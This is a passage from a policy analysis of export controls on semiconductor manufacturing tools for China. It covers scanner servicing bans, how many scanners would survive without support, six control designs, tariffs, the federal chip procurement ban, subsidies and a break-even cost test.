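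Two earlier cases show that the effect of withdrawing toolmakers' engineers depends heavily on how established the fab is. In October 2018 the United States restricted Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that was still preparing for mass production. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the project stalled within months. In October 2022 American engineers had to leave YMTC, which already had working production lines and experienced staff, but it kept producing flash memory and has since expanded.

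Restricted fabs have therefore run American etching, deposition and inspection tools for four years without normal American support. That is strong evidence that most such tools would keep working under a wider servicing ban. It is weaker evidence about scanners, because ASML has serviced its machines in Chinese fabs throughout that time.

The effect on scanners would also depend on which chips they print. As a rule of thumb, a new layer can be misaligned by up to about a fifth of the half-pitch. That allows an error of about 9 nm on the tightest layers of a 28 nm chip but only 4 nm on a 7 nm chip, and multi-patterning often requires better than that. WinFuture lists the NXT:1980i's accuracy as 2.5 nm when wafers move between matched machines. If the error grew to 5 nm because of poor calibration, the scanner would be too inaccurate for the finest layers of an AI chip but still accurate enough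 for a car chip.

A servicing ban would therefore affect advanced production first, machine by machine. Across the whole country the result could be the reverse, because Chinese officials could send the best machines, parts and engineers to the advanced fabs. A 7 nm line making 50,000 wafers a month needs about 30 scanners. Starting with 400, the number left would fall like this, with no replacements:

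| Share of working scanners lost each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 360 | 324 | 262 |
| 25% | 300 | 225 | 127 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 25 |
| 90% | 40 | 4 | 0 |

If a quarter of its scanners failed each year, China could keep 30 running for about nine years, or for more than three years even if half failed annually. A line of that size would stop soon only if the prediction of a shutdown within a year were almost literally true.

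The table understates how hard redistribution would be. Moving a scanner takes weeks of dismantling, installation and calibration, which ASML's specialists do best. Memory makers would also compete for the scanners that still work. On the other hand, every broken scanner would provide parts for others, and the table leaves out Chinese replacements, though these would help only a little at first. According to Tom's Hardware, the scanner that SMIC has been testing is comparable to an ASML model from 2008. A maker that builds 20 scanners a year also could not replace 100 that fail.

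The likely effects of a servicing ban in its first year differ by tool:

| Tool | Likely result after a year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners on advanced lines | Large loss of output, but no complete stop | Alignment drifts and laser parts run short |
| Immersion scanners on 28–40 nm lines | Many still running, with more downtime | Looser tolerances, but advanced fabs may take their parts |
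| Dry scanners | Most still running | Simpler machines and more second-hand parts |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning tools | Most still running | Copied parts and Chinese substitutes |
| Inspection and measurement tools | Older ones running, newest ones less accurate | Specialised optics and software, with few Chinese substitutes |

These are judgements, since no government has cut off a whole country's scanners before. Much depends on how many spare parts Chinese fabs have stockpiled, and they have had good reason to stockpile them since the bill appeared in April.

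### Parts, people and information

A government can enforce a servicing ban much more effectively against parts than against people. A laser chamber from San Diego has to pass through customs, and Cymer can record the serial number of the scanner that needs it. ASML already needs American permission for some servicing work. In 2023 and 2024 it applied for US licences to send items to two Huawei-linked fabs and its own Chinese repair subsidiaries, and BIS had approved none of those applications when the House committee examined them. But no American or Dutch official can stop a former ASML engineer in Wuhan from adjusting a machine.

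Parts are easier to smuggle than whole scanners because they are smaller and the same types are sold legally to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere. If the MATCH Act passed in its June form, companies could also keep supplying parts for dry scanners at ordinary Chinese fabs, and some of those scanners may use the same laser parts. Cymer and Gigaphoton could compare each order with the expected use of the customer's machines. They would probably notice if a fab that usually needed ten laser chambers a year ordered 25, but small diversions from many fabs would be hard to detect.

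A servicing ban would also deprive the United States and its allies of information. Foreign engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly see the machines. They know which ones have been moved, what upgrades the owners have made and roughly how heavily the machines are used. According to 快科技, one of ASML's objections to a ban is that it would no longer know the machines' condition. ASML doesn't necessarily share what it knows with governments, but after a ban it would have much less to share.

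The House committee seems to recognise part of this problem. It wants to require licences for servicing at advanced fabs, but would let BIS grant them where the work is needed to protect "the integrity of the underlying export-controlled item", citing some lithography machines as an example. But an engineer who checks that nobody has moved or altered a scanner will usually also leave it in better working order.

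## Which forms of control would cost less?

The narrowest controls under discussion would affect less than $2 billion of toolmakers' yearly sales, and the broadest nearly $40 billion. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a CSET paper published before any of the large US rules, compared three designs for controls.

The simplest option was to control lithography alone. Scanners differ sharply from node to node, and a fab that cannot get one has no use for the accompanying etching and deposition tools. This option required only Dutch and Japanese cooperation, but the Dutch might refuse. In that case, the United States and Japan could control other tools that China could not make, such as certain etchers and ion implanters. Khan expected such rules to be harder to write and to stop working sooner, because Chinese toolmakers had better prospects outside lithography.

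The third option, controlling both groups, was the most complex. But the United States would be giving up some of its own sales, which might persuade the Dutch to join. And if China spent billions developing its own scanners and succeeded, it would still lack the other tools.

Khan also estimated how much Chinese tool spending each threshold would have covered in 2021: $1.1 billion at 16 nm and below, $7.5 billion at 28 nm and below, and $9.6 billion at 45 nm and below. In 2022, BIS chose the 16 nm threshold, which by these estimates would have covered about a seventh as much spending as the 28 nm threshold.

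Those estimates are now far too low, since the five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024. Khan also thought fabs were unlikely to divert tools from older lines to advanced ones, because there was no precedent. The wafer bridges and Hua Hong's reported 7 nm project have made that assumption hard to defend. As a safeguard, he suggested refusing licences to any company that owned an advanced fab until it sold the fab. The MATCH Act treats SMIC similarly.

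Khan wanted to control a tool only if China could not make it and every producing country took part. Fewer tools meet the first condition today, because Chinese companies supply more than a third of the etching tools that China buys. The second condition is in doubt even for scanners, because the Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act.

### Six designs compared

The sales in this table are yearly and include machines that toolmakers might sell elsewhere instead.

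| Design | Sales affected | Allied consent needed | Effect on Chinese toolmaking | Enforcement load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners only | About $5 billion, nearly all ASML's | Netherlands, and Japan for Nikon | Reserves a market that Chinese companies cannot fill for years | Light: about 65 machines a year |
| Servicing of ASML's machines only | About $1.5 billion | Netherlands | More work for Chinese repair firms and makers of copied parts | Moderate for parts, very heavy for people |
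| Key components for Chinese toolmakers | Perhaps $1–3 billion | Japan, Germany and other countries that make parts | Slows it at first, then helps Chinese parts makers | Heavy: small parts with many other uses |
| All 300 mm tools | Most of $38 billion | Every major toolmaking country | Large boost, especially in etching and deposition | A simple test, but thousands of machines a year |
| All mature-node tools | Nearly all of $38 billion | The same countries, plus those with large second-hand dealers | Largest boost, because older tools are easiest to copy | Heaviest |
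| Photonics-specific tools | Probably under $1 billion | Germany above all, for laser reactors | Small, because China is already strong in assembly and testing | Light, but leaves most of the process open |

A ban on immersion scanners would affect about a seventh of the sales that a 300 mm rule would, but it would still block the machine that a new 7 nm line most needs. It would also make new 28 nm lines uneconomic for many fabs. The 300 mm rule would affect roughly $30 billion more in sales, mostly of tools that make less advanced chips or that a fab would not buy without a scanner.

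*Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) makes the best case for the broader rule. Fabs make advanced chips only on 300 mm wafers, so a buyer could not evade the rule by lying about a tool's purpose. McGuire adds that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make chips no finer than 90 nm, which is roughly where 300 mm production begins. The rule would therefore cover about the range in which China still needs foreign equipment.

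The 90 nm limit applies to a whole production line but not to each tool in it. Lithography is the main reason for the limit, while some Chinese etchers already work at 14 nm. A 300 mm rule would give the makers of those etchers more customers and do little more than a scanner ban to stop 7 nm production. The best case for the rule is Khan's insurance argument, which is stronger now that a Chinese company is reportedly building immersion scanners. But the insurance is expensive, and it loses value as Chinese companies learn to make the other tools too.

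A ban on servicing tools everywhere in China would cost more than the table shows because it would also reduce sales, since few fabs would pay some €70 million for a scanner that nobody could maintain. A ban covering only fabs that make advanced chips would cost less. McGuire suggests a way to do this under existing law. A US rule called General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to service an item that they know was involved in an export violation. BIS could announce that it presumes such violations at the listed advanced fabs, and ASML would then need a licence to work there. This would still cause a quarrel with the Dutch, who would see it as another American claim of authority over a Dutch company.

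### Components and materials

Of the six designs, only a control on components would directly slow Chinese toolmakers. The United States already bars most of them from buying American parts, but McGuire points out that toolmakers often design their machines to accept parts from competing suppliers, and that Japan is the other large source. A Chinese toolmaker that loses an American power generator can often fit a Japanese one instead. The existing control therefore works only partly, though American suppliers have already borne much of its cost. If allies joined, most of the new cost would fall on the allies' companies.

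That cost can only be guessed at. Chinese toolmakers sell about $11 billion of machines a year. If parts account for half the value of those machines and foreign companies supply 20–50% of the parts, they have $1.1–2.8 billion of annual sales at risk.

The American Enterprise Institute proposes restricting complete machines first and leaving components to later legislation. This order makes sense for preventing smuggling but would help Chinese toolmakers. If a ban on scanners began in 2027 and a control on parts in 2029, Chinese toolmakers would have a protected home market for two years while they could still buy foreign parts. Starting both at once would be better. Even then, a Chinese buyer could get around the control on parts by ordering in the name of a solar-panel factory, because many of the parts are ordinary pumps, valves and power supplies.

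McGuire also proposes banning Chinese chipmaking tools from the United States and from any fab anywhere that uses American tools. This would cost fabs outside China little today, because Chinese toolmakers sell mostly at home, and it would limit the foreign competition that a scanner ban might eventually create for ASML. It would be unworkable inside China, because nearly every Chinese fab uses both kinds of tool and Beijing's buying rule requires new lines to include Chinese ones.

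Another option, which is in Khan's paper but gets little attention in the current proposals, is to control exports of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Every exposure needs it, and immersion scanners use their own types. Japan, the United States and South Korea make the advanced kinds. Fabs use up photoresist continually and cannot store it for years because it degrades, so controls would affect the 400 or so immersion scanners already in China without any need to track the machines or stop engineers from working on them.

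Controls on materials such as photoresists would put far fewer sales at risk than controls on scanners, but the effects could be severe. Fabs use the same materials for 28 nm car chips and memory, so a cut-off could quickly cause shortages that controls on new tools would produce only gradually. Japan would also face most of the retaliation, and China is already penalising Japanese exports. China would have a strong reason to develop its own photoresists, which is probably easier than developing a scanner.

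### Tariffs on Chinese chips

Instead of restricting tools, a government worried about depending on Chinese chips could discourage its own companies from buying them. Doing so would not need allied consent, and toolmakers would lose few sales at first. But it may not stall the growth of mature-node production inside China, which McGuire argues only tool restrictions can do.

The United States has begun to do this with tariffs. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) penalise unfair foreign trade practices. After a year-long investigation of China's chip industry, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) imposed a new tariff on Chinese semiconductors, on top of an existing 50% tariff. The new rate is zero until 23 June 2027 and then rises to a level that USTR must announce at least 30 days earlier. If Congress delays the MATCH Act until 2027, as IO+ reported it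 might, its decision and USTR's decision on the rate could come within months of each other.

The tariff's main weakness is that it covers chips, wafers and parts but not the finished goods that contain them. An American company that imports $10 of Chinese chips for each industrial controller it builds pays $5 in tariffs at the present 50% rate. A competitor in Mexico can put the same chips into the same controller and send it to the United States without paying that tariff. The tariff therefore encourages companies to move assembly abroad and keep using Chinese chips. USTR's investigation covered chips inside cars, medical devices and power equipment, but the resulting tariff does not apply to them.

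Another problem with a chip tariff is that American customs officials generally treat a chip as coming from the country where it was packaged. A chip made in Shanghai and packaged in Malaysia can count as Malaysian, while a Nexperia chip made in Germany and packaged in China counts as Chinese. A tariff based on where the wafer was made would fit the purpose better, but many importers don't have the records they would need.

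Broader tariffs would cover finished goods but not distinguish between the chips inside them. USTR (2026) announced in November that 14 economies had unfair excess capacity in manufacturing. According to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026), most Chinese goods would face tariffs of up to 20%, and goods from the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan up to 15%. The proposed tariffs are not in force, and the comment period runs until 5 January 2027. A Chinese washing machine would face the same rate whether its chips came from Shanghai or Dresden, so the tariff would give its maker no reason to change them.

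These tariffs could also make controls on tools harder to negotiate, since they would penalise the Netherlands and Japan while Washington was asking both to give up sales. Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argues that the tariffs will hurt American efforts against excess capacity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said that a broad semiconductor tariff is also planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). This tariff would favour American fabs over both allied and Chinese ones.

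### The federal procurement ban

Section 5949 of the 2023 defence authorisation act is narrower. From 23 December 2027, it bars federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT, YMTC or their affiliates. The government can add other companies it finds to have ties to a country of concern. For critical systems, the ban also covers equipment that works with a device containing these chips, such as a ground station that controls a drone.

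The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) set out the proposed rules in February, with comments due by 20 April. No final version appears to have followed yet, but the statute sets the starting date. The rules would apply to purchases of any size. Sellers would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into where their chips come from, certify the result, and report any banned chip within 72 hours of finding it. Agencies could keep the equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it, and commercial products with no alternative source would be exempt until 23 December 2028.

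The ban has large gaps. It does not name Hua Hong or China's many smaller mature-node chipmakers. Companies making a reasonable inquiry can also rely on what suppliers tell them, and a supplier three steps away in the supply chain may not know which fab made a five-cent part. Companies that report a banned chip in someone else's product are protected from civil liability, which gives them less reason to stay silent but doesn't help them detect the chips.

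The federal government buys only a small part of the world's electronics, but the ban could also affect many private sales. Suppose a company sells 100,000 routers a year, 5,000 of them to federal agencies, and replacing the Chinese chips adds $1 to the cost of each. Changing every router would cost $100,000 a year, while changing only the federal ones would cost $5,000. If designing, testing and stocking a separate federal version would cost more than $95,000 a year, the company will change them all. Wiley, a law firm, notes in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* that compliance may require companies to redesign products. Redesign makes the ban costly for sellers, but in this example it would remove Chinese chips from twenty times as many routers as the government buys.

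### Subsidies

Subsidies add capacity outside China instead of restricting it inside. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for manufacturing, including $2 billion set aside for mature nodes. A separate tax credit now covers 35% of the cost of toolmaking factories and new fabs at any node, but only if construction starts by the end of 2026. In Europe, Germany is giving €5 billion to a Dresden fab owned by TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The fab should eventually make 40,000 wafers a month, mostly for cars and industry.

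Five such fabs would make 200,000 wafers a month and cost €25 billion in aid. Spread over ten years, that is €2.5 billion a year, close to the €2.7 billion of revenue that ASML would lose in the middle case worked out earlier. The two sums are not equivalent, because the aid pays for fabs that will keep producing chips and would buy tools from ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron.

A new fab still needs customers, and Chinese competitors may undercut it for years. Governments could then be paying for idle machines or making further payments to keep the fab open. This risk is a reason to combine subsidies with purchasing rules, which encourage buyers to pay slightly more for chips made outside China. Khan also suggested using public money to fund research at companies that lose sales because of export controls, in order to win over their governments. The April text from the U.S. House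 of Representatives would only require officials to report on what incentives allies might need.

None of these measures would stop a Chinese fab from using an immersion scanner to make AI chips. They are an alternative to tool controls only when the aim is to reduce dependence on Chinese mature-node chips.

### A break-even test

A simple test can help to decide whether an extension is worthwhile. Let C be its yearly cost, p the chance that the technology it restricts turns out to matter for security, and B the yearly benefit of the control if it does. The extension is worth its cost if

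p × B > C

The numbers that follow are only illustrations. For a ban on immersion scanners, C could be about $3 billion:

1. ASML's lost profit in the middle case is €1.5 billion, or about $1.8 billion.
2. A one-in-three chance of a minerals ban costing $3.4 billion and a one-in-ten chance of a magnet shortage costing $13.5 billion come to about $2.5 billion. Spread over five years, that is $0.5 billion a year.
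3. Losses to suppliers and chip buyers, plus the cost of enforcement, might add $0.7 billion.

If a control covered all mature-node tools, toolmakers might replace half of their $38 billion in Chinese sales with sales to other customers and lose the rest. At a gross margin of 50%, they would lose $9.5 billion of profit. Adding $2.5 billion for all other costs brings the total cost, C, to $12 billion. A photonics control that covered the shared tools would cost nearly as much, perhaps $11 billion, because it would have to restrict the same scanners and etchers.

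Chipmakers already use immersion scanners to make 7 nm chips, so p is high. Photonic tools would matter in the same way only if optical computing became competitive, so p is low. Nobody has measured B, and the table assumes $20 billion a year for both types of tool.

| | Immersion scanners | Photonics, through the shared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technology matters (p) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
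| Benefit if it does (B) | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected benefit (p × B) | $16 billion | $2 billion |
| Yearly cost (C) | $3 billion | $11 billion |
| Benefit needed to break even (C ÷ p) | $3.8 billion | $110 billion |

The scanner ban easily breaks even, but the photonics control would need a benefit nearly thirty times as large to do so. The American Enterprise Institute calls inaction on scanners "far costlier than any trade-off" but does not estimate the cost.

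The table assumes that each control works. If r is the chance that it changes what China can do, the test becomes p × r × B > C. The scanner ban then passes only if r is at least 19% (3 ÷ 16). That is a fairly low threshold, but the ban might not meet it in the first few years. The American Enterprise Institute itself expects that the scanners already in China can print the 1.6 million logic dies (unpackaged chips) that Huawei wants in 2026. If so, a ban on new machines would matter only once China tried to make far more than that.

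For photonics, r is probably very low, since two scanners could print the world's supply of photonic chips for optical modules. A control on laser reactors alone might cost only $0.3 billion a year and would break even if r were 15%. Even an r of 15% is doubtful, because Chinese companies can buy finished lasers and already run their own compound-semiconductor lines.

By the same method, mature-node controls meant to prevent a shortage would cost more than the damage they prevent. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a Chinese cut-off as costly as the 2021 shortage, which cost carmakers $210 billion in revenue, and that tool controls would reduce the damage by a quarter. The expected benefit is about $1 billion a year (0.02 × 0.25 × 210), against a cost of $12 billion. Counting other industries would raise the benefit, but it would have to be twelve times as large to match the cost.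 Subsidies of about $3 billion a year would also cost more than the expected benefit if they reduced the damage by the same amount, but their true cost is lower because much of the money pays for chips that buyers want anyway.

The test leaves out the effect of a control on p itself. If Chinese companies could not get immersion scanners, they would have more reason to invest in optical computing. If that investment raised optical computing's chance of success from 10% to 12%, and success would cost the United States and its allies $20 billion a year, the scanner ban would add an expected cost of $0.4 billion a year. A ban can also speed up Chinese scanner production, which would reduce the ban's future benefit.

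Adding up costs and benefits across countries also obscures how they are distributed. The United States would get much of the security benefit of a scanner ban, while ASML and its suppliers would bear most of the direct cost. A control can therefore be worth its cost to the allies as a group but not to the Netherlands, unless the others compensate the Dutch.

Governments could wait to see whether optical processors succeed before restricting photonic tools. Waiting can weaken controls when a buyer uses the time to stockpile, as China did with immersion scanners. But it would make little difference in photonics, because China already has more than enough scanners to make photonic chips.
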